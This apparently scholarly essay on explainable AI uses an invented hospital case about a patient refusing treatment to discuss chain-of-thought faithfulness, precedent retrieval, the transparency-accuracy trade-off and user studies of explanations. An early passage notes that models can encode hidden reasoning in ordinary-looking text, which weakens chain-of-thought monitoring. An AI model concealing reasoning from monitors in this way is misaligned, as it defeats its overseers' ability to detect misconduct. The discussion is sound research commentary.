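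Their distinction is fair, but what the text leaves out matters. The paragraph about the patient doesn't need to cover every weight in the network. But if the head of the ward's opinion changed "try again" to "accept", a paragraph that doesn't mention it omits the fact the patient would most want to know. Zaman and Srivastava also show that a cue can affect the output through a text that doesn't mention it. The opinion might lead the text to give more weight to the patient's rights, and that argument might then lead to "accept". The text would be a real step in producing the output, but it would still conceal the opinion's influence on the argument.

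A hospital can also force the answer to depend on the text. Lyu and colleagues had a language model translate a question into a small computer program, which an ordinary interpreter then ran. Similarly, the model could read the patient's file and output only h=1, d=1 and b=0, and the hospital's persuasion rule could produce the recommendation from those values. The trace of that last step would be as faithful as MYCIN's. But the network would still have set d=1, and in a disputed case that value may be the only point of disagreement.

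People can use a chain of thought to monitor AI systems for misconduct even if it is unfaithful, as long as it is a reliable sign of certain behavior. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, whose title suggests that a chain of thought may be "highly informative" despite being unfaithful. But the text could be unreliable even for monitoring, since Roger and Greenblatt showed that models can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary to a human reader.

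Given the 2026 results, written reasoning is useful mainly for the influences it mentions. If the text mentions the opinion of the head of the ward, staff have something to investigate. They can conclude little from its absence, because about 30% of the influenced answers in Young's study did not acknowledge the influence by the stricter measure. Rates also vary too much between models for a hospital to apply one model's rate to another.

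### Precedents in the prompt

A search program can find the hospital's stored files most similar to the new patient's and add them to a language model's input. The model can then cite those files by name in its recommendation.

This makes part of the argument easy to check. The doctor can open P1's file and confirm that the case exists, that the doctors tried again, and that the danger and doubt were the same. A simple program could also apply Horty's two conditions. These checks don't rely on the model's account of itself, so they would catch an invented case or a misreported outcome. If the case passes, the doctor has a justification based on a real decision, however the network produced its recommendation.

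The model's stated reasons don't show that P1 decided the answer. The model might have written "try again" even without P1's file, and cited the file because arguments of this type usually cite something. The evaluation of ProEthica's approach measured only relevance and usefulness, so it doesn't show whether P1 decided the answer.

The hospital can test the precedent's influence as it would test a planted cue, by changing P1's file to say that the doctors accepted the refusal and running the model again several times, since its output may vary. If the recommendation becomes "accept", P1's outcome affected it. If the recommendation stays the same, P1 may have been irrelevant, or the patient's danger may have been enough without it. The hospital would then have to remove both the precedent and the danger at once, because testing them one at a time can fail, as it did with danger and doubt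 in the small network.

A retrieved file can also influence the model for a bad reason. P1's file might carry the ward head's signature, and the model might give weight to that instead of the similarity between the patients. The hospital could test this by changing only the signature and checking whether the recommendation changes.

### Marks for the verdict

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. None of the papers investigated whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, such as the judgment of crowdworkers or experts. Fewer than half asked for a justification, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

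Most of the papers that graded reasoning relied on people's opinions, which are evidence only of how plausible the reasoning seems. Seven used some form of "moral Turing test", in which people compare a model's moral judgments with a human's without knowing which is which. In several of these, the model's output did as well as the human's or better.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that nearly all the test cases state the morally relevant facts, as the invented case does with h, d and b, so the models don't have to find them. They judge that only one paper made models pick out what mattered from a stream of raw information. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before answering. In a real hospital, the hard part might be noticing in forty pages of notes that the patient asked about blindness twice and nobody replied.

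In their view, a justification is valuable only if it expresses considerations that the model would treat as equally binding in similar cases. The hospital could test this without examining the network's internals. It could write eight versions of the patient's file, one for each combination of danger, doubt and burden, and collect the model's recommendation and stated reasons for each. Suppose the model writes that staff should try again with the current patient because she may not have understood the risks. If it still recommends trying again when the file makes clear that she understood them, but now gives the danger to her as the reason, the doctor learns that clearing up the misunderstanding would not have been enough to change the advice.

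## Whether transparency costs accuracy

A hospital might reasonably prefer a system that nobody can follow if it made fewer mistakes than one that everybody can. Many people assume that hospitals face this choice. Their argument has three steps:

1. The most accurate model for a task is usually a complex one.
2. People cannot follow complex models.
3. A hospital that insists on a model its staff can follow must therefore accept more errors.

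Accuracy here means the share of cases in which a model's output matches the recorded answer. For a model that predicts deaths, the recorded answer is whether the patient died. In the invented case of the patient who refuses treatment, it is only what earlier doctors or the ethics committee decided, so a more accurate system is one that reproduces their decisions more often.

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in a 2001 article, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He compared single decision trees with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The forests made fewer errors, on some data sets less than half as many, but they contain too many trees for a person to follow how they reach a prediction.

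DARPA, the US defense research agency, made the same claim in its 2016 announcement of a program on explainable AI, using a chart that shows methods becoming less explainable as their performance rises. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that comparing a decision-tree program from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would be fair.

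Her doubt also applies to Breiman's comparison. The 1984 program, CART, builds a tree one question at a time and never checks whether a different opening question would have led to a better tree. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that CART rarely finds a tree that performs close to the best available. A forest's lead over a CART tree may therefore be much larger than its lead over the best tree.

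### Loans, arrests and manholes

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use a model they can read from the start, instead of adding explanations to a black box. Added explanations can misrepresent how the black box works, she says, and the black box often isn't more accurate, at least on structured data (tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of missed payments).

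In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released data on loan applicants for a competition and told entrants to build a black-box model that predicted defaults, then explain it. Rudin and colleagues compared seven types of model on this data, which has 23 features.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% | 0.799 |
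| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine (straight boundary) | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who defaulted than to one who didn't, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The readable additive model scores groups of related features and then combines the scores. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the exact ranking of the models means little, but the neural network clearly had no advantage. A decision tree with only seven end points also reached about 72%, and a modern program found it in 8.1 seconds.

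Rudin helped design the additive model in the top row. She complains elsewhere that researchers tune their own methods more carefully than competing ones, and the same bias could affect this comparison. The figures also come from models of about 2022, so a bank choosing a model today should repeat the comparison with newer neural networks.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It requires more than 130 facts about each defendant. She compares COMPAS with a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

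The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret model may be no better than a public one, but it provides little evidence about whether complex models are more accurate than simple ones. Rudin's other evidence on reoffending is more relevant because it shows that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predict reoffending about equally well.

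A program called CORELS found the three rules by making this quantity as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. This keeps the list short but sacrifices some accuracy on the training cases. The list may still be just as accurate on new cases, because rules that help with only a few training cases often reflect coincidences.

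A model with few inputs can also be more accurate in use than its test results suggest. Rudin notes that typing errors in COMPAS forms sometimes determine bail decisions. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, but only 3% of forms with three entries will. COMPAS also seems to leave out the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to account for it herself, which is hard to do properly without knowing what the score already covers.

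Interpreting a model can help make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, including its manholes, from messy records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods' predictive performance differed by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret its results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

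Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more work. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computing problem, and someone who knows the subject has to choose features that make sense. Many organizations have no staff who can do this. She suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require sellers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This seems easier to defend, because it would produce the evidence needed to decide whether the stronger rule is worthwhile.

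### Many models, nearly equal

In the same article, Breiman also noted that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. People now use this idea against his claim, because if there are many good models, some of them may be simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

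R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

F is the collection of models under consideration, and L(f) is the average error of model f on the training data. The Rashomon set contains every model in F whose error is within θ of the lowest, where θ is the extra error tolerated. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that falls in this set.

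The invented case is small enough to count the models. A rule must give one of two recommendations for each of eight kinds of patient, so there are 256 possible rules. The hospital's precedents settle four kinds and leave the other four open, so 16 rules agree with every precedent. With θ = 0, those 16 rules are the Rashomon set, and the ratio is 1/16. Three of them are easy to state:

| Try again if there is... | h, b | h | d | none |
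|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger and doubt | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Danger | Try again | Try again | Accept | Accept |
| Danger, or doubt about a mild treatment | Try again | Try again | Try again | Accept |

Only the last rule gives the same answer as the hypothetical neural network for every patient, so the hospital could replace the network with that one-sentence rule and lose no accuracy. It could also use the shorter rule about danger alone, which is just as accurate on the settled cases.

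But the three rules disagree about cases the precedents don't settle. If a woman understands her danger and refuses treatment, the first rule would accept her refusal, while the other two would call for another attempt. Accuracy can't determine which rule is right. A hospital that chooses the first rule because it gives more weight to informed refusal can defend that choice openly, but if it trains a network and uses whatever rule results, it makes the choice without noticing.

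The loan models, which used real data, also relied on different features. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's error rose. Boosted trees depended most on an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, logistic regression on how much of her available credit she was using, and the additive model on her recent credit inquiries. Scrambling credit use raised the logistic model's error by 23% but had almost no effect on the additive model's error. An applicant could receive a faithful explanation from either model and still reasonably ask why the bank chose the one whose reasons counted against her.

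### How likely is a simple one?

A large Rashomon set doesn't necessarily contain a simple model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of all the models. If one model in a hundred is good and 500 models are simple, the chance that none of the simple models is good is 0.99^500, which is less than 1%.

In practice, Rashomon ratios are far smaller than one in a hundred. The researchers estimated the ratio on 38 data sets, using decision trees up to seven questions deep and a tolerance of five percentage points. Even the ratios they considered large were about one in 10³⁹. At that ratio, a random sample of simple models would almost certainly contain no good ones.

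The argument therefore depends on a different assumption: every good complex model has a simple model close to it. If small changes in a model cause only small changes in its error, that simple model will be nearly as accurate. The more good models there are that differ widely from one another, the more of these simple models there must be. The assumption is plausible for tables of records, because a shallow decision tree can often approximate a deep one. It is much less plausible for a network that recognizes faces, and the theorem doesn't establish when the assumption holds.

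The experiments give it some support. Where the ratio was large, five learning methods of different complexity scored within about five percentage points of each other on training data, and all did about as well on new data. The researchers never found a large ratio together with large differences between methods. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) therefore recommends running several kinds of method as an easy check. If they perform similarly, a good simple model may well exist. The check isn't conclusive, because the methods sometimes performed similarly even when the measured ratio was small.

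With a tolerance (θ) of five percentage points, a researcher may call two models almost equally good even if one makes 500 more mistakes among 10,000 patients. A hospital should set θ according to what a mistake would do to a patient.

### What noise does

Semenova and another group of colleagues have tried to explain why good simple models seem so common in medicine, lending and criminal justice. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), their answer is that outcomes in these fields are noisy. Whether someone commits a crime within two years depends partly on chance events, such as finding a job, that no record contains. They describe four steps from noise to simplicity:

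1. **Noise makes a model's error harder to measure.** Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients, and then someone flips 20% of the recorded answers at random. The model now appears to be wrong about 26%. In a sample of 100 patients, the typical error in that estimate rises from 3.0 to 4.4 percentage points.
2. **Models do worse on new cases than on training cases.** When estimates are less certain, a flexible model can more easily fit accidents in the training data.
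3. **The analyst chooses a simpler type of model.** She sees the gap when she tests the model on cases she held back. In experiments with decision trees, the best depth fell as the researchers added noise.
4. **A larger share of the simpler models are good.** As trees grow deeper, the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones. The researchers proved this for certain trees under stated assumptions, and found the same pattern for trees and linear models across 19 data sets.

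The invented case shows more directly how noise enlarges the set. Suppose the hospital has 100 past decisions, 25 for each of the four settled kinds of patient, and the doctors always agreed. A rule that gets one kind wrong then makes 25 errors, so with a tolerance of one percentage point the set still has 16 rules. Now suppose that, for patients with doubt and burden, 13 teams accepted the refusal and 12 tried again. The best rule makes 12 errors, and a rule with the opposite answer for those patients makes 13. Both are within the tolerance, so the set doubles to 32 and now includes a very simple rule, "try again whenever there is doubt".

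In this example, noise raises the best available rule's errors from 0 to 12, so choosing a simple rule now sacrifices less accuracy. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that their link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. They have shown convincingly that noise makes simple models more competitive, but not that every noisy problem has a good readable model.

The disagreement may not be noise. The 12 teams that tried again may all have been meeting the patient for the first time, while the other 13 had already had several conversations with theirs. The features h, d and b don't record this, but the doctors' notes might. If they do, a network given the notes could predict all 25 decisions, and no rule limited to the three features could match it. The Rashomon argument applies to models that use the same information, so it can't show that a short list of features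 is enough.

Transparency can also reduce accuracy when someone wants a readable copy of a model they have already chosen. Rudin and colleagues point out that the model always gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs contain no noise and a simpler copy will usually lose some accuracy. Nugent and Cunningham cite a 1998 experiment in which Pedro Domingos extracted a readable model from a group of models that voted together. The copy kept only 60% of the accuracy gained by voting. These losses are a reason to train a readable model on the original records instead of on a black box's answers.

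### Asthma and the risk of death

A pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk is the standard example of why people want readable models. In the 1990s, a US research project tested ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. That difference is large enough that the network would have been the better choice on accuracy alone.

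One of the other methods, a rule-based model, linked asthma to a lower risk of death, an effect of the intensive care that asthmatic patients had received. The researchers could have removed that rule. They had no such easy way to correct the neural network, which had learned from the same patients and might also contain other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. They decided that the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

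So transparency did cost accuracy in the 1990s, at least on paper. Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a small number of charts for pairs of features. A doctor can look at each curve and see how much it adds to the risk. On the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients, the results were:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
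| Curves and pairs | 0.858 |
| Curves only | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The readable model did slightly better than the random forest and the boosted trees. The comparison didn't include a modern neural network or use the records on which the old network had its large lead, so it doesn't show that readable models would always have caught up. It does show that a readable model can be more complex than a plain weighted sum. Much of the accuracy that seemed to be lost to transparency may have been lost because the readable models were too simple.

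The new model also mistakenly learned that asthma lowers risk, but because the model was readable, doctors could see the asthma term and correct it. The correction could easily lower the model's score on the old records, because asthmatic patients in those records did survive more often. Researchers who compared only test scores might choose the more dangerous, uncorrected model.

The researchers could have tested their neural network for this fault by adding asthma to a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell, but someone would have had to think of asthma first. With a readable model, a doctor can check every term, including those she would never have suspected.

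### Photographs, speech and free text

The case for a trade-off between transparency and accuracy is much stronger for images, speech and text. Rudin accepts that the choice of method matters a great deal for images and speech, and that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. Rudin and colleagues also call neural networks the clear choice for images and text.

Whether transparency reduces accuracy depends on the features available to the model. In a loan record, someone has already turned a person's history into meaningful columns. A photograph of a wound contains only the brightness values of individual pixels, and no single pixel indicates an infection. Someone could measure the wound's width and color by hand and use those numbers in a readable model, but it would miss anything nobody had thought to measure. A neural network learns its own features from the pixels, which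 makes it accurate but hard to follow.

Some sets of images are easy to classify. Rudin and colleagues note that almost any method can recognize handwritten digits in a standard collection, because the digits are easy to tell apart. Many different models can perform well when classes are widely separated, as they can when data are noisy.

For harder images, Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the black boxes researchers derived them from. She says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, provided that people define interpretability broadly enough for each field. Her claim depends on that broad definition, under which a prototype network counts as interpretable even though a doctor still can't tell whether it matched dead tissue or a shadow. If the hospital requires a transparent model, such a network doesn't qualify, even if it is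 as accurate as a black box.

Free text is probably the most important kind of input for ethical advice. Delphi accepts almost any everyday situation described in a sentence, while MedEthEx can handle only 18 kinds of case. MedEthEx's readable principle may well be as good as any other model on those 18, but it can't answer a question about lying to a friend. Much of the loss from insisting on readable models would come from such questions, which accuracy tables omit because they list only the cases that every model can attempt.

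Rudin and colleagues would allow black boxes where the model is always right, where nobody needs a reason, or where there is no practical way to build a readable model. The last exception is the hardest to apply. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that most people never try to build a readable model, so they can't know whether it is possible. A hospital could ask for evidence of a serious attempt, including the results, before accepting this exception.

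### The price of a case base

Case-based systems avoid some of this difficulty because they can store a patient's story along with her features. But to compare cases, a program still needs coded factors, which people usually have to record from each file. If each file takes 20 minutes, coding 10,000 past patients takes more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of one person's work. A neural network trained on the original notes doesn't need this coding, although someone must still provide the correct answers for its training.

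The accuracy of a case-based system is also limited by how well its stored cases represent the patients who will arrive. Suppose a hospital has coded 10,000 patients on 20 yes/no features, and every combination of features is equally common. The closest stored case to a new patient will typically differ from hers in two features. If the hospital adds ten more features, the closest case will typically differ in five. Real patients resemble each other more than this, so the matches will be better, but recording more features still leaves fewer close precedents for each new patient.

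Designers can make case-based reasoning more accurate by comparing cases in a more elaborate way. Goel (2023), in *Investigating the duality of CBR*, did this with 30,000 credit records. The usual method learned one weight for each of 23 features and was right 79.8% of the time. Goel first sorted the records into three groups, then used one weight per feature to choose a group and another to compare cases within it. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, but matches became harder to check because each feature now had two weights instead of one. The result is preliminary and includes no comparison with a neural network. Goel plans to look for the points at which a small gain in accuracy starts to require too great a loss of interpretability.

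A doctor can at least see when a case-based system lacks good matches. If the closest patient on file differs from her own patient in five ways, the screen can list all five, and she can decide to ignore the precedent. The hypothetical neural network's probability gives her no such warning, because it is highest for a kind of patient that no precedent covers.

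## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Suppose a screen lists five differences between a doctor's patient and the closest patient on file. The list is useful only if the doctor decides better because of it. Researchers have run experiments on questions like this, but they have measured different outcomes. In the invented case, a doctor who sees "try again" next to P1's file might:

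- like the explanation
- trust the system more
- get better at predicting what the system will recommend for other patients
- make a better decision about this patient

Any of these can happen without the others. She might find P1's file clear and reassuring, and then follow a wrong recommendation. A hospital presumably cares most about the last outcome, but most studies of case-based explanation asked people for their opinions, which are easier to collect. There are few studies of any kind. Gates and Leake surveyed sixteen projects and found that five had tested their explanations on people, and one of those five had tested them on only two people.

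### Cases that convince

The first test of past cases as explanations used a program that predicted whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit. Its 37 participants rated how convincing they found predictions shown with a similar past case, a rule or no explanation. Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, reported that participants found predictions significantly more convincing with cases than with rules. This supports the common view that people find cases natural as explanations, but people can also find a wrong prediction convincing.

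Twenty years later, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson used the pub scenario again in *Cases are King*, with 89 participants who each judged predictions about 12 drinkers. Participants rated on five-point scales whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future. Every explanation showed the most similar past drinker, either alone or with one of three additions: a table of similarities and differences, the same comparison in sentences, or the most similar drinker with the opposite result.

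All four formats got favorable ratings, but the one with the opposite result did worst, scoring about 0.4 points lower than the table for good information and convincingness and 0.3 lower for trust. These scores don't necessarily count against showing doctors precedents on both sides, because the researchers had deliberately chosen drinkers for whom about half the predictions were wrong, and did not tell the participants which. People should not have much confidence in a system that does no better than a coin flip, so the format that lowered their confidence may have been the most useful of the four, though ratings can't show whether it was. Gates and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which such counterexamples had little effect overall but helped when people thought the recommendation was incorrect.

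They also tested whether it matters if users see how the system finds a case. Some participants entered all the facts at once, while others answered a series of questions that narrowed the search. The ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers find this encouraging for systems that use a neural network to judge similarity, since users may not mind that they can't follow the search. I find it less encouraging because a twin system shows a case that the neural network never looked up, and if users don't care where a case came from, good ratings won't reveal the difference. The evidence that users don't care is limited, though, because answering questions shows a user only part of the search, and 90% of the participants had a background in science or technology.

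Doctors have responded well to cases too. Doyle and Cunningham, in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, tested a program that advises on bronchiolitis, a lung infection. It shows a past patient, a text about the relevant features and an estimate of its own confidence. They concluded that this made the system more useful to practitioners. The program may choose a patient closer to the borderline between the two decisions instead of the most similar one. To support admitting a child, it might show a slightly healthier child whom doctors also admitted. This resembles Horty's *a fortiori* reasoning. Experts preferred cases chosen this way for bronchiolitis, but people did not in two other domains, including blood alcohol. According to Gates and Leake, 106 experts judged their confidence in the bronchiolitis system and whether its cases were appropriate, and 14 compared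 the two ways of choosing a case. These expert opinions don't show whether any child received better care.

### Zeros beside a six

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments, with 349 people in total, on a twin system like the one that retrieved similar-looking zeros to explain a misread 6. People who saw the examples judged the network's mistakes to be more correct than people who saw no examples did.

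The examples may have helped people understand the mistake better. If a 6 looks like several of the zeros in the training data, reading it as a 0 is a more reasonable error than it first seems. Knowing this helps an engineer who wants to find out what caused the error, but a doctor needs to notice that the answer is wrong, and an explanation that makes it look less wrong could make that harder. Still, the participants were rating how correct the answers seemed, so a higher rating doesn't mean they would have acted on a wrong answer.

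*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports that the examples did not increase people's trust in the network and affected only how they perceived errors. The number of errors reduced trust once the network got more than 4% of its answers wrong. This result fits the title of an earlier evaluation of case-based explanations, *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005).

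### Too many bathrooms

Some explanations help people predict a system's output. Gates and colleagues mention an experiment in which counterfactuals were slightly better for this than causal explanations. The largest experiments on the question, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), also tested whether people who could predict a model used it better. Across four experiments, 3,800 people were asked to estimate apartment prices with help from a model.

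The model predicted apartment prices as a weighted sum of features. People saw a version with either two or eight features, and in each group some saw the weights while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behavior came from the display.

As the researchers expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model more closely could have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, they said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates were just as far from its predictions.

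The third experiment measured influence more directly. People gave an estimate, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final estimate. The researchers calculated

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight again did not differ meaningfully between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

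The researchers also included two apartments that the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't, although one would expect them to spot the problem. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

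The weights probably distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, where people made their own estimates before seeing the model's, those with the clear versions corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights for those who read it. A hospital could easily do both, by asking the doctor for her own view before showing the recommendation and by flagging patients who are unlike those in its records.

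### Better than either alone?

A doctor and a system together could in principle do better than either one alone, if she follows the system when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. In the first apartment experiment, the combination always came second:

| Apartments | Smallest average error | Middle | Largest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary ones | Model alone | Person with model | Person alone |
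| One bedroom, two bathrooms | Person alone | Person with model | Model alone |

People moved towards the model's prediction whether it was good or bad. Moving part of the way can still make a price estimate more accurate. If an apartment is worth $1 million, and the person estimates $900,000 and the model $1.2 million, the midpoint of $1.05 million is closer than either estimate. A doctor who must choose between "try again" and "accept" has no midpoint, so she is more accurate than the system only if she overrides more wrong recommendations than right ones.

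In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how well people tell right predictions from wrong ones when they see explanations. They ran 19 small studies with 950 people, using photographs of birds and everyday objects. In the bird studies, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one, with a 25% chance of guessing right.

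| Explanation | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Picked the correct species from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes in a decision tree) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only birds the network classified correctly. When the network was wrong, people using GradCAM picked the right species 26.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

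Suppose a hospital system that chooses between two options gives the right recommendation for 80 of 100 patients, and doctors accept its advice at the ProtoPNet rates. They would accept about 59 of the 80 right recommendations and reject about 9 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 68 correct decisions, 12 fewer than if they had accepted every recommendation. At these rates, the doctors' judgment improves the results only if the system is right less than about 63% of the time. Doctors know far more about patients than these participants knew about birds, so their rates could be much better, but a hospital would have to measure them.

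*HIVE* can't show that the explanations caused people to accept wrong predictions, because nobody judged the predictions without explanations. Since the species names were hidden, there would have been nothing to judge. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that *HIVE* grouped the prototypes by species and hid their scores, although many prototype networks don't work this way, and that it asked for finely graded ratings of vague concepts, on which people differ greatly. These objections are reasonable, but a complete ProtoPNet explanation for one prediction contains ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. Kim and colleagues simplified it after pilot studies. Given the results of the apartment study, showing everything might have made people's judgments worse.

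The participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the photograph the network had matched to it. For ProtoTree, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's scores, and for ProtoPNet there was no significant relationship. So the gap between what a network matches and what a person sees, as with the shadow on the wound, also occurs outside contrived examples.

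Yet people valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving. A hospital that asked its staff which system they preferred might therefore buy the less accurate one because of explanations that don't help them find its mistakes.

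### How a good explanation can do harm

When a doctor sees only a recommendation, such as "try again", she has to compare it with her own view of the patient. An explanation adds reasons, usually only ones that favor the recommendation. Those reasons are evidence for the recommendation only if the system would have given worse reasons for a wrong one. If it can justify wrong recommendations as convincingly as right ones, its explanations will make her more likely to accept both.

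A program that searches for supporting cases is especially prone to this, because a large case base nearly always contains a supporting case. The program could cite P1, whose refusal was doubtful, for the patient who understands her danger and refuses a burdensome treatment. A busy doctor might well miss that difference, but she might have remembered that her patient understood everything if she had not been shown P1's file.

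Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept advice that they should have rejected. The experiments here only weakly support this account of how it arises. The handwriting studies compared people with and without explanations, but measured their ratings rather than their decisions. The apartment studies measured decisions, but the harm seems to have come from distraction, since pointing out the odd rooms removed it. A doctor with too much to read needs a shorter screen, whereas one who has read a persuasive argument for the wrong answer needs to see the case against it. None of these studies tested the fluent paragraphs that today's language models write, which could easily cause both problems.

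### Checking the answer

An explanation is most likely to help when it lets the user check the answer with less effort than working it out from scratch. The note about the apartment's rooms did this, because anyone can see, without understanding the model, that three bathrooms are odd for one bedroom. If a language model recommends "try again" on the grounds that the patient asked about blindness on pages 12 and 31 of her notes and nobody replied, the doctor can check those pages. The doctor can't check a SHAP value of 0.825 for danger this way, because it describes the network's score and nothing in the patient's notes could show it to be wrong.

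Counterfactuals give the user something specific to check, such as whether the record is right about the burden of the treatment. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports an experiment with 286 people that compared several conditions, including counterfactuals, cases, feature importance and no explanation. It highlights the benefits of counterfactuals and the shortcomings of confidence scores.

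At Rabobank, a Dutch bank, analysts review transactions that a model has flagged as possible fraud. An earlier study by researchers working with the bank had suggested that SHAP explanations alone did not help such experts make better decisions. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) therefore presents a tool that gives analysts evidence about whether the model was right to flag a transaction, instead of explaining why it did. The tool plots similar past transactions as dots, with more similar ones closer together, and colors each dot by whether the transaction turned out to be fraud.

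The researchers estimated the benefit by simulation. The simulated analyst's confidence that an alert is fraud is the share of similar past transactions that were fraud, with closer ones counting for more. Suppose the nearest transaction, at distance 1, was fraud and two others, at distance 2, were legitimate. Their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so fraud has half the total weight and the confidence is 50%. On three of four data sets, including the bank's, this confidence was mostly better than the model's own at ranking real positives above false alarms. On the bank's data, it typically took at least about 20 past transactions to beat the model, so showing only the most similar one may not be enough.

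Real analysts might not weigh the dots so carefully. Four analysts who tried the tool rated its usefulness 5.64 out of 7 on average, but *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* did not measure whether the tool helped them catch more fraud.

### What a doctor can check in a retrieved case

In a minute or two, a doctor can check P1's details and whether P1 forces the same outcome, but this establishes only that the recommendation agrees with an earlier decision.

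In the fraud example, the past cases include the correct answer, or something close to it, because the bank later learned which transactions were fraudulent. P1's file records only what a team decided. To check whether the team was right, the doctor would have to think through P1's case as well as her own patient's, which is more work than assessing her patient without a precedent.

She may also be unable to tell whether a case is relevant. Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2009), in *Gaining insight through case-based explanation*, point out that a program may select a case using subject knowledge that its user lacks. An experienced doctor would know why a false belief and pressure from relatives both make a refusal doubtful, but a patient's family might see only two people with different problems.

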